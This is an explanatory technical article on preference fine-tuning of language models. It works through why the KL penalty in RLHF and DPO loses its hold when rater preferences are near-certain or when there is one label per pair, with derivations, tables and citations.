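# Why KL regularisation weakens when preferences are near-certain, and what this does to preference fine-tuning of language models

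## Preference fine-tuning and the KL penalty

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People, or another model used in their place, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then shifts the model towards answers like the ones picked. Most methods also keep the model near its starting point with a penalty that grows as the model moves away. The usual penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

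Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty. People often restate this claim in ways that change its meaning, and distinguishing the two versions requires some formal setup.

### Pairs, policies and distance

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI sampled several summaries of each of a set of Reddit posts and paid labellers to choose the better of two. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. Labellers compared summaries and did not have to give absolute scores, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had found people struggle to do consistently at a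 fine-grained level in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

A policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is a rule for choosing actions. Here it is just the language model, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over whole responses to a prompt. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model that training should stay close to, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The KL divergence between them, for one prompt, is

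$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses. The reference splits its probability 50/50 and the trained policy splits it 90/10. The divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Here are a few more cases, including a reference that gives the first response only 1%:

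| Policy's split | KL from a 50/50 reference | KL from a 1/99 reference |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 90/10 | 0.37 | 3.82 |
| 99/1 | 0.64 | 4.50 |
| 100/0 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

The values in the right-hand column are large because this direction of the divergence heavily penalises putting probability where the reference has little, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. More important for what follows, the divergence, and therefore the penalty, stays finite even when the policy puts all its probability on one response, provided the reference gives that response some probability. With an even reference, the divergence reaches $\log 2$, and the last step from 99% to 100% adds about 0.06 nats. If the two distributions were swapped, the divergence would be infinite in the bottom row.

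Ziegler and colleagues tuned their training to reach a KL divergence of 6 nats from the original model on one writing task and 10 nats on another. For comparison, sampling 1,000 responses from the original model and keeping the best-scoring one gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats.

### The objective, and why it has a penalty in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps after the data collection. The trainer first fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number $r(x,y)$, so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. The trainer then looks for the policy that maximises

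$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Azar and colleagues write $\tau$ for the same quantity.

Preference fine-tuning uses a KL penalty, rather than simply maximising the reward, because the reward is an estimate. It is fitted to a limited set of comparisons between responses of a particular kind, and is reliable only on responses of roughly that kind. Ziegler and colleagues gave this reason and two others. The penalty keeps some variety in the output, and in their style tasks, where labellers judged whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, it kept the text coherent and on topic.

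Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the same reward model with different values of $\beta$, and had labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. This is usually called over-optimisation.

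Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more finely by replacing the human with a large "gold" reward model, which they could query as often as they liked. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. Raising $\beta$ made training settle at a smaller KL on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping early would, and did not measurably improve the score at a given KL. They warned that this could depend heavily on training settings. Taken at face value, the result means that the penalty is useful for limiting how far the policy moves but does little to steer it in a better direction.

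How far the policy can safely move from the reference model depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives an achievable gain in true reward that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller learned ones fitted this form closely. Because the dependence on $M$ is logarithmic, a much larger dataset justifies only a slightly larger move. If the KL penalty stopped binding, the policy could move much further than the data justify.

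### From preferences to a loss

To get from choices to rewards, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It takes the probability $p$ that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ to be

$$p(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

with the prompt left out to save space. Turned around, the reward gap equals the logit of the preference probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A gap of 0 means raters split evenly, 2.2 means 90% of them choose $y$, 4.6 means 99%, and no finite gap gives 100%. Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$ over the recorded pairs.

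This assumption about people can fail. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that score differences must sum to zero around any three responses, which rules out cyclic preferences and also many transitive ones. If 90% of raters choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, Bradley–Terry requires 98.8% to choose A over C. If the real figure is 95%, no reward function fits all three figures, however large the network.

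Given a reward, the best policy has a closed form. Write the KL term inside the expectation and collect everything into one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\Big].$$

The denominator on the right does not sum to 1 over responses, so divide it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and call the result $\pi^*$. The objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$. Only the KL depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The maximum is therefore at

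$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Ziegler and colleagues used this formula in 2019 to check how close their training came to the best possible result (Lambert works through the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course). The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the two-response example, with an even reference, a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds become $e^2$ to 1, or about 88/12. If the worse response has a reward of 0, the objective at these odds is 0.72. Putting all the probability on the better response would lower it to 0.65, because the added KL penalty would exceed the added reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

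Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses the same formula backwards and skips the reward model. It needs one more quantity, the log-ratio margin

$$h_\pi(y_w,y_l) = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

which measures how much further the policy leans towards the preferred response than the reference does, in log odds. It is zero when training starts from the reference. The derivation then runs:

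1. Take logs of the closed form for both responses and subtract. $Z$ cancels, leaving $r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \beta h_{\pi^*}$.
2. Put that into Bradley–Terry: $p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(\beta h_{\pi^*})$.
3. Fit a trainable policy to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, which means minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big]$ over the pairs.

The resulting loss contains no KL term. RLHF estimates the KL divergence from fresh samples and subtracts it as a penalty, whereas in DPO the coefficient $\beta$ appears only as a multiplier on $h$. Any limit DPO places on divergence from the reference model comes from the derivation above, which assumes that the preference probabilities correspond to finite reward gaps.

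When Bradley–Terry holds, RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that the match also requires the RLHF optimum to give $y_w$ more probability than $y_l$. The three steps above do not need that condition, because they use only the difference between two log ratios, regardless of which response is likelier overall. But the worry behind the condition is fair. If the reference gives the preferred response odds of 1 to 100, a reward gap of 1 with $\beta = 0.5$ raises those odds to only about 7 to 100, and the optimal policy still produces the worse response most of the time. A positive $h$ means only that the policy has raised the preferred response's odds against the other relative to the reference. Wills and colleagues add that both responses can lose probability while $h$ rises, with the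 lost probability going to a response that no rater saw.

### What "deterministic" refers to

Papers in this area call a preference probability of 0 or 1 "deterministic". Azar and colleagues define this probability, $p$, as the chance that a randomly drawn rater shown $y$ and $y'$ picks $y$, so a value of 1 means that every rater in the population would pick $y$. Ordinary judgements of text are far less uniform. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which would put $p$ at about 0.84 if every pair were equally contested. Real datasets surely mix pairs on which raters are nearly unanimous with pairs on which they split about evenly.

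Labels in a dataset can look certain when the preferences behind them are not. Each recorded comparison is a single random draw that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. When one rater judges each pair, the observed share of raters preferring the winner is 100% for every pair, even those on which the population is evenly split.

Synthetic experiments blur these two cases. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so a tiny difference in score produced the same label as a large one. The preference probability in such an experiment is 1, because the labels follow a fixed rule. Aouad and colleagues treated the cases separately, with one theorem for labels that follow the true ranking exactly and another for labels drawn at random from a Bradley–Terry model.

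A language model's policy is near-deterministic when it puts almost all its probability on one response, so that repeated samples are almost always the same. We can't infer from this whether raters agree about that response. A model might produce the same haiku on every request even though readers are evenly split on whether it is better than the alternative. It might also answer a sum correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others, even though every rater prefers the correct answer.

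Popular accounts tend to put the weakening here. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024), a blog post that the data-platform company wrote with MantisNLP, has the penalty becoming less effective "as the model's predictions become more deterministic". Azar and colleagues wrote that it becomes "weaker and weaker the more deterministic the preferences". These are different claims. (Further down, the same post does speak of deterministic preferences, in describing IPO, the alternative objective that Azar and colleagues proposed.)

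A charitable reader could take "predictions" to mean DPO's predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. Wills and colleagues treat $\sigma(\beta h)$ as this probability, and it does approach 1 as training fits a certain preference. But the post explains "deterministic" as "predictable" and describes a model that is "already confident", which most readers will take to mean confident in its own answers. The predicted preference is a poor guide to that confidence. Suppose $\beta = 1$. If the reference and the policy both put 99.9% on $y_w$ and the rest on $y_l$, the policy is nearly deterministic, yet $h = 0$ and the predicted preference is 50%. If the reference has odds of 1 to 1,000 on $y_w$ and training raises them to 1 to 10, the predicted preference is 99%, but the policy still picks $y_w$ only about one time in eleven.

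In Azar and colleagues' argument, the preference probability that is near 0 or 1 is an input to training. The raters and the number of labels collected for each pair determine it before the first update. The policy may become near-deterministic as a result, but it need not start that way. The argument applies in full to a model that still gives two answers equal probability, as long as the raters aren't evenly split between them.

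## Why near-certain preferences override the penalty

RLHF and DPO both turn a preference probability into a reward gap by taking its logit, and the logit grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Azar and colleagues worked out the consequences using a more general objective, in which the trainer can replace the logit with another function.

### The general objective

Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the responses raters compared, and let $\Psi$ be any function that never decreases as $p$ rises. The objective, which they call ΨPO (Ψ-preference optimisation), is

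$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each response has a score $g(y)$, the average of $\Psi(p(y\succ y'))$ over opponents $y'$ drawn from $\mu$. The policy should give high-scoring responses without moving too far from the reference. The objective contains no reward function, so it still applies when no reward function can reproduce the preferences. Setting $\Psi(p)=p$ gives IPO, which a later section covers, and setting $\Psi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ gives RLHF and DPO, provided Bradley–Terry holds.

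The RLHF half of the proof is short. The closed form from the previous section applies with $g$ in place of $r$, so the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{g(y)/\beta}$. Under Bradley–Terry the logit of $p(y\succ y')$ is $r(y)-r(y')$, and averaging over opponents gives

$$g(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}[r(y')].$$

The second term is the same for every $y$ and disappears when the probabilities are normalised, leaving the RLHF optimum.

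If many raters judge a pair and a share $p$ of them choose $y$, the pair contributes $-p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$ to the DPO loss. The derivative with respect to $h$ is $\beta(\sigma(\beta h)-p)$, which is zero when $\beta h$ equals the logit of $p$. The RLHF optimum has $\beta h = r(y)-r(y')$ on every pair, so it minimises all the terms at once.

This proof needs a policy that can match every logit. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the correspondence between rewards and policies for tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable probability for each response. A real language model shares its parameters across responses and may have to compromise. The comparisons also have to cover every response. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses of which raters only ever compare two. The data then fix the ratio between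 those two, and any amount of probability can go to the third. (They show this for their own loss, but the same is true of DPO's.)

When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the equivalence can fail badly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B to A, and both beat a poor response C, which loses to B with probability 0.99 and to A with probability 0.999999. If $\mu$ is uniform over the three, the average logit is 4.47 for A and 1.67 for B. At $\beta=1$ with a uniform reference policy, the ΨPO optimum makes A about 16 times as likely as B, because A's near-certain win over C outweighs its loss to B. RLHF and DPO would rank B first, because a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks responses by average win rate, which is higher for B.

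RLHF and DPO still agree in this example. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods share an optimum, whether or not Bradley–Terry holds, as long as some set of finite rewards fits the preferences best. With two responses and $p=1$, no finite rewards fit best, because widening the reward gap always improves the fit. The logit of 1 is also undefined. Statements about certain preferences therefore describe the limit as $p$ approaches 1.

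Yang and colleagues want to add a condition to the equivalence. This condition matters less here because, as $p$ approaches 1, the reward gap eventually grows large enough to satisfy it at any $\beta$.

### Small gains and large gains

The slope of the logit is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, which is 4 at $p=0.5$, about 101 at 0.99 and about 10,000 at 0.9999. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.60 means that ten more raters in every hundred choose the response, and it adds 0.405 to the logit. Raising $p$ from 0.9900 to 0.9933 adds the same amount, although only one more rater in every three hundred chooses the response. The two gains count equally in the objective, so they justify the same movement away from the reference.

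Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider one response that beats a fixed comparison answer 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. At $\beta=1$, RLHF multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about ten. They argue that if the comparison answer is already good, a person would find little difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

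The first of these complaints is weaker than it looks. If Bradley–Terry is right, win rates of 99% and 99.9% against a common opponent imply that 91% of raters would choose the second response over the first when shown both. Win rates of 0.9900 and 0.9933 imply a 60/40 split in a direct comparison, just as 0.50 and 0.60 do, so the two gains are equal under the model. The complaint holds only if the model describes people badly at the extremes (two good answers might both beat a poor one nearly always while raters split evenly between them), or if the share of raters who prefer an answer is a bad measure of how much better it is. Wang and colleagues make the second argument, writing that Bradley–Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities".

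Their point about reliability is harder to answer, because separating a preference probability of 0.9900 from one of 0.9933 by two standard errors takes about 6,000 comparisons for each response, while separating 0.50 from 0.60 takes about 200.

Errors of this kind also affect predictions for unlabelled pairs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers three options where $i$ beats $k$ with probability 0.99 and $k$ beats $j$ with probability 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, $i$ then beats $j$ with probability 0.67. Suppose two trained models miss the 0.99 by 1% in opposite directions, so that one learns 0.9999 and the other 0.9801. Their predictions for $i$ over $j$ are then 0.995 and 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first, but its formula gives 0.995.) Two policies trained on those rewards at $\beta=1$ would differ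 in their odds between $i$ and $j$ by a factor of about 200.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper bound near 0 and 1. Their proof covers any smooth, symmetric, increasing function of a score difference whose values run from 0 to 1, so replacing the sigmoid with a similar curve, such as the normal cumulative distribution function, would not remove the sensitivity.

### Two responses

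With only two responses and a reference that gives each of them half, the optimum of RLHF and DPO is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The table shows the probability this gives to the preferred response.

| Preference probability $p$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | over 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
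| 0.99 | over 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 0.999999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 1 (limit) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\beta=1$ the policy reproduces the raters' split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this kind of match as the goal and calls it preference matching. Its motivating example is a 51/49 split, where maximising reward without regularisation yields a policy that always gives the majority's answer. A penalty with $\beta=0.1$ would lower the share of that answer to about 60%.

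The first column shows that small values of $\beta$ produce near-deterministic policies even from ordinary preferences. A trainer who dislikes the result at $p=0.8$ can raise $\beta$ to 5 and get 0.57. Azar and colleagues describe a different effect, shown in the bottom row, where raising $\beta$ changes nothing.

Whether $\beta$ is large depends on the units of reward. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) separates two quantities that DPO's $\beta$ combines, the coefficient $\lambda$ on the KL term and the scale $s$ of the noise in raters' choices. A reward gap $\Delta r$ gives a preference probability of $p=\sigma(\Delta r/s)$. DPO's $\beta$ is the ratio $\lambda/s$, and preference data cannot determine $\lambda$ and $s$ separately.

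Raters may agree almost unanimously because one response is far better, or because the difference is small but obvious, such as a single typo in an otherwise identical paragraph. In the typo case, the noise is tiny and the reward gap is modest. The policy that best trades reward against KL has a margin of $h=\Delta r/\lambda$, which stays finite however close $p$ gets to 1. To reach that margin, DPO would need a much larger $\beta$ for that pair than for others. Standard DPO uses one $\beta$ for the whole dataset, which in effect assumes that choices are equally noisy on every pair, so it always treats near-unanimity as an enormous reward gap.

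### A finite cost against an infinite reward

Section 4.2 of Azar and colleagues' paper has the heading "Weak Regularisation and Overfitting", and it is easy to come away thinking that the penalty shrinks. It has the same size at every $p$. If a policy always answers $y$, the sum that defines the KL divergence has a single term, and the penalty is

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\big(-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

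With an even reference and $\beta=5$, the KL penalty is at most $5\log 2\approx 3.47$. The reward gap is 1.39 at $p=0.8$, 4.60 at 0.99 and 13.8 at 0.999999, and it grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also states that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term.

A finite reward gap never makes the policy certain, even when the gap exceeds 3.47. Let $q$ be the policy's probability of $y$. As $q$ increases, the expected reward grows at a rate of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the penalty grows at a rate of $\beta\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The optimum is where the two rates are equal. Although the total penalty stays below 3.47, its rate of growth goes to infinity as $q$ approaches 1, so the rates become equal before $q$ reaches 1 unless the reward gap is infinite.

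*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that if the reference gives every response a nonzero probability, the KL-regularised optimum does too. It concludes that the model cannot collapse to a "deterministic or low-support distribution". The proof holds for finite rewards, but the guarantee is very weak. With two responses, $\beta=0.1$ and $p=0.99$, the worse response keeps a probability of about $10^{-20}$, which is too small for it to be sampled in practice.

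The KL penalty for always giving the same long response can be large, but it is finite. Suppose a response has 200 tokens (word pieces), each with probability one half under the reference. Always giving that response produces a KL of 139 nats, or a penalty of 13.9 at $\beta=0.1$. If all other responses are tied with one another, the preference for this one has to rise just above 0.999999 before the optimum gives it half of the total probability. A preference of $p=0.99$, which gives a gap of 4.6, would leave it vanishingly rare. The penalty is much smaller in the two-response example because the reference there starts at 50%. This starting point stops mattering only in the limit as $p$ approaches 1.

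DPO reaches the same limit without a KL term in its loss. At $p=1$ a pair's contribution is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which falls as $h$ grows and has no minimum. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument and adds that $\beta$ can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but cannot change where it ends up. If gradient descent acts directly on $h$, then once $\beta h$ is large, each further unit of $h$ takes about $e^\beta$ times as many steps as the unit before, a factor of 1.1 at $\beta=0.1$ and 148 at $\beta=5$. A run with a large $\beta$ may well stop while the policy is still close to the reference, even when the preference is certain.

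The infinite reward comes from inferring rewards through Bradley–Terry, and a trainer who assigns rewards directly avoids it. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) has a realistic case of $p=1$, where each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. Its appendix repeats the argument that DPO must then drive the incorrect solution's probability to zero at any $\beta$. The paper's own training method gives correct solutions a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1. The preference is still certain, but the reward gap is now finite, and in the KL-penalised objective with $\beta=5$ a gap of 2 would move a policy that starts at 50/50 only to 60/40.

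In the maths case, the limit may not be a bad outcome, since most trainers would be happy with zero probability on a wrong answer. According to the paper, however, correct and incorrect solutions share much of their text, so training that strongly lowers the probability of the wrong one can lower the probability of the right one too. This is a claim about how neural networks generalise, and the argument from infinite rewards doesn't establish it, though it does give a reason to expect training to keep lowering the wrong solution's probability for longer than it should.

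A KL penalty can also fail when rewards are finite and no rater is certain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty allows arbitrarily high utility. Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors. The heavy-tailed result and that of Azar and colleagues both depend on reward outgrowing the penalty, but evidence for one is little evidence for the other.

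### Preferences just short of certainty

Azar and colleagues derive a zero probability for the worse response at $p=1$, and from this they conclude that the penalty gets weaker the more deterministic the preferences are. The conclusion is correct, but the weakening is gradual. To hold the preferred response at 60% in the two-response case, the trainer needs

$$\beta = \frac{1}{0.405}\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

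which is 3.4 at $p=0.8$, 11.3 at 0.99 and 34 at 0.999999. Each tenfold fall in the share of dissenting raters adds about 5.7 to the required $\beta$. For any $p$ below 1, a large enough $\beta$ will keep the policy as close to the reference as the trainer likes. "The penalty has no effect" is true only at the endpoint, and even there the order of the limits matters. Let $\beta$ go to infinity first and the policy stays at 50/50 for every $p$ below 1. Let $p$ go to 1 first and the policy is deterministic for every $\beta$.

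A large $\beta$ is an awkward remedy because it applies to every pair in the dataset. At $\beta=34$, a preference with a one-in-a-million chance of going the other way moves the policy to 60%, as intended, but an 80% preference moves it only to 51%, so training discards most of what the raters said about ordinary pairs.

Few pairs would need such treatment if trainers knew the true preference probabilities. For the summarisation researchers, $p$ is about 0.84, so the reward gap is only 1.7, and $\beta=5$ keeps the policy at 58%. But trainers don't know $p$, and they usually have only one label per pair to estimate it.

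## What happens with one label per pair

If a pair has only one label, the preference looks certain no matter how divided the raters are. Adding a few more labels helps less than one might expect. The table shows the chance that all the labels on a pair agree.

| True $p$ | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
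| 0.95 | 100% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

Azar and colleagues use $p=0.8$ as their example. With only a few labels per pair, all of them can easily agree, which makes the estimate of $p$ equal to 1. The fitted policy then gives zero probability to the losing response at any $\beta$. It takes 14 labels to bring the chance of unanimity below 5%. With a single label, the wrong response wins in one out of five such pairs, and the policy then gives zero probability to the response that most raters prefer.

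Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that some public datasets have only two responses and one label per prompt. DPO's optimum then does not depend on the reference for any $\beta$. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't change this.

### A loss with no minimum

Recall that the DPO loss on a pair with one label, $\ell(h)=-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, has no minimum. Its derivative is negative at every finite $h$:

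$$ \ell'(h) = -\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta h}}.$$

Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, shows how fast the margin grows. Let $t$ be the learning rate times the number of steps, and let the flow act directly on $h$, so that $dh/dt = \beta/(1+e^{\beta h})$. With $z=\beta h$ this becomes $(1+e^z)\,dz = \beta^2\,dt$. Integrating from $z=0$ at $t=0$ gives

$$z + e^z - 1 = \beta^2 t.$$

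The left side grows without limit only if $z$ does, so the margin passes every level in finite time, whatever $\beta$ is. Here are the times for a policy that starts at 50/50, with an even reference:

| Probability of the preferred response | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 47 | 10 | 2,400 |
| 99% | 104 | 103 | 380 million |
| 99.99% | 243 | 10,000 | $4\times10^{18}$ |

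A $\beta$ of 5 speeds up the first small move, then nearly stops the policy somewhere past 90%. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the growth of $h$ slows by less than half over the whole table. These times are useful only for comparison, because real training changes $h$ through the network's weights, and the widely used Adam optimiser rescales gradients by their recent size, which cancels part of the slowdown.

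DPO does contain a penalty of a kind, and it is instructive to see why it fails here. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into a part that depends on the labels and a part that doesn't. For one pair, with a share $p$ of labels favouring $y_w$, the split comes down to

$$\log 2 \;-\; \big(p-\tfrac12\big)\beta h \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{fair coin}\,\big\|\,\text{coin with heads probability } \sigma(\beta h)\big).$$

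The middle term rewards a larger margin. The last term penalises any margin other than zero. It is a KL divergence between two coins, whereas the one in RLHF is between two policies. As $\beta h$ increases, the reward grows at a rate of $p-\frac12$ and the penalty at a rate of $\sigma(\beta h)-\frac12$. For any $p$ between $\frac12$ and 1, the two rates become equal at a finite margin. At $p=1$, the reward grows at a rate of one half, and the penalty's rate is below that at every finite margin.

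### What the optima look like

Fisch and colleagues extend the argument to a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Each pair's margin can then vary independently of the others, so the loss splits into one term per pair. It follows that every margin is infinite at every optimum, for any $\beta$ (their Proposition 1).

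Their Corollary 1 describes the policies that achieve this. If the reference gives every response some probability, a policy is optimal exactly when it gives no probability to any rejected response and some probability, however little, to every preferred one. (A language model never outputs an exact zero, so training can only approach these optima.) The corollary places no limit on responses outside the dataset. Suppose raters preferred A to B and never saw C, the reference is even over all three, and $\beta=1$:

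| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.095 |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.00001% | 99.9% | 0.0001 |

The second policy nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged, and its loss is about a thousand times lower.

The argument depends little on the assumption that pairs don't overlap. The UltraFeedback dataset has four scored responses to each prompt. Following common practice, Guo and colleagues take the best response as the preferred one and a random other as the rejected one, which leaves one pair per prompt. Even where pairs overlap, the margins stay finite only if the labels conflict. If A beat B and B beat C, DPO still drives both ratios to infinity, and B ends with no probability although it won a comparison. With one label per pair, labels can conflict only by forming a cycle, in which C also beats A.

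Real language models do break the other assumption, because they share parameters across responses. Fisch and colleagues give a second example in which sharing makes the problem worse. A bag-of-words model ignores word order and draws each word independently from one set of word probabilities. Suppose its vocabulary has ten words, all equally likely at the start and in the reference, and it is trained on a single pair in which "the cat sat" beat "the dog sat". "The" and "sat" cancel out of the margin, so training only raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog".

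| Odds of "cat" over "dog" | "the cat sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 20 to 1 | 0.22% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.008% | 79% |

The preferred response becomes less likely because "cat" takes probability away from the other two words in it. Fisch and colleagues prove that in this model probability moves to responses made up only of the words whose counts differ most in favour of the preferred response, and that the preferred response's probability falls most when the two responses are nearly alike. They also prove that an upper bound on this probability never rises during training. Their summary that preferred outputs "catastrophically plummet" is right about the end of training, but the bound starts at 1, so it barely constrains the probability early on. In this example, the preferred response roughly doubles in probability before it falls.

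### Ratios leave absolute probabilities open

Because the DPO loss depends only on ratios, it leaves the absolute probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$ open. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination, and suggest that in practice both probabilities tend to shrink. Supervised fine-tuning has already made the labelled responses far likelier than meaningless text, so any drift will probably lower them, and once the margin is large the loss supplies almost no gradient to bring them back. (Experiments on language models do find such declines.)

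This problem is separate from the missing minimum. If a hundred labels on a pair split 80/20, $h$ would have a finite target, but the absolute probabilities of the two responses would still be undetermined.

Guo and colleagues trace the underdetermination to the label-free penalty. In principle, this penalty covers every pair of responses and is zero only when the policy equals the reference. But standard DPO estimates it from the labelled pairs alone, where it depends only on ratios. With the full penalty, any optimum multiplies the probabilities of all unlabelled responses by the same factor. It multiplies the probabilities of winners by a larger factor and those of losers by a smaller one. Even then, an optimum exists only if the penalty has enough weight.

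### Whether a separate reward model helps

Azar and colleagues also suggest why RLHF may suffer less than DPO. With labels of 0 and 1, the best-fitting rewards are infinite, but trainers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching them. The resulting underfitted model has finite gaps between rewards, so the KL penalty can hold the policy near the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model. Fisch and colleagues similarly argue that any reward model with real-valued outputs implies preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. They use this as part of their case for training policies to match a reward model's scores.

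Finite gaps can still be far too large. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 5 all but eliminates the rejected response. But a finished reward model does restore the trainer's control over where the policy ends up, because its gaps no longer change once policy training begins. Raising $\beta$ to 5 brings the margin down to 1, a split of about 73/27 if the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy. In DPO, the same change would only slow the policy down.

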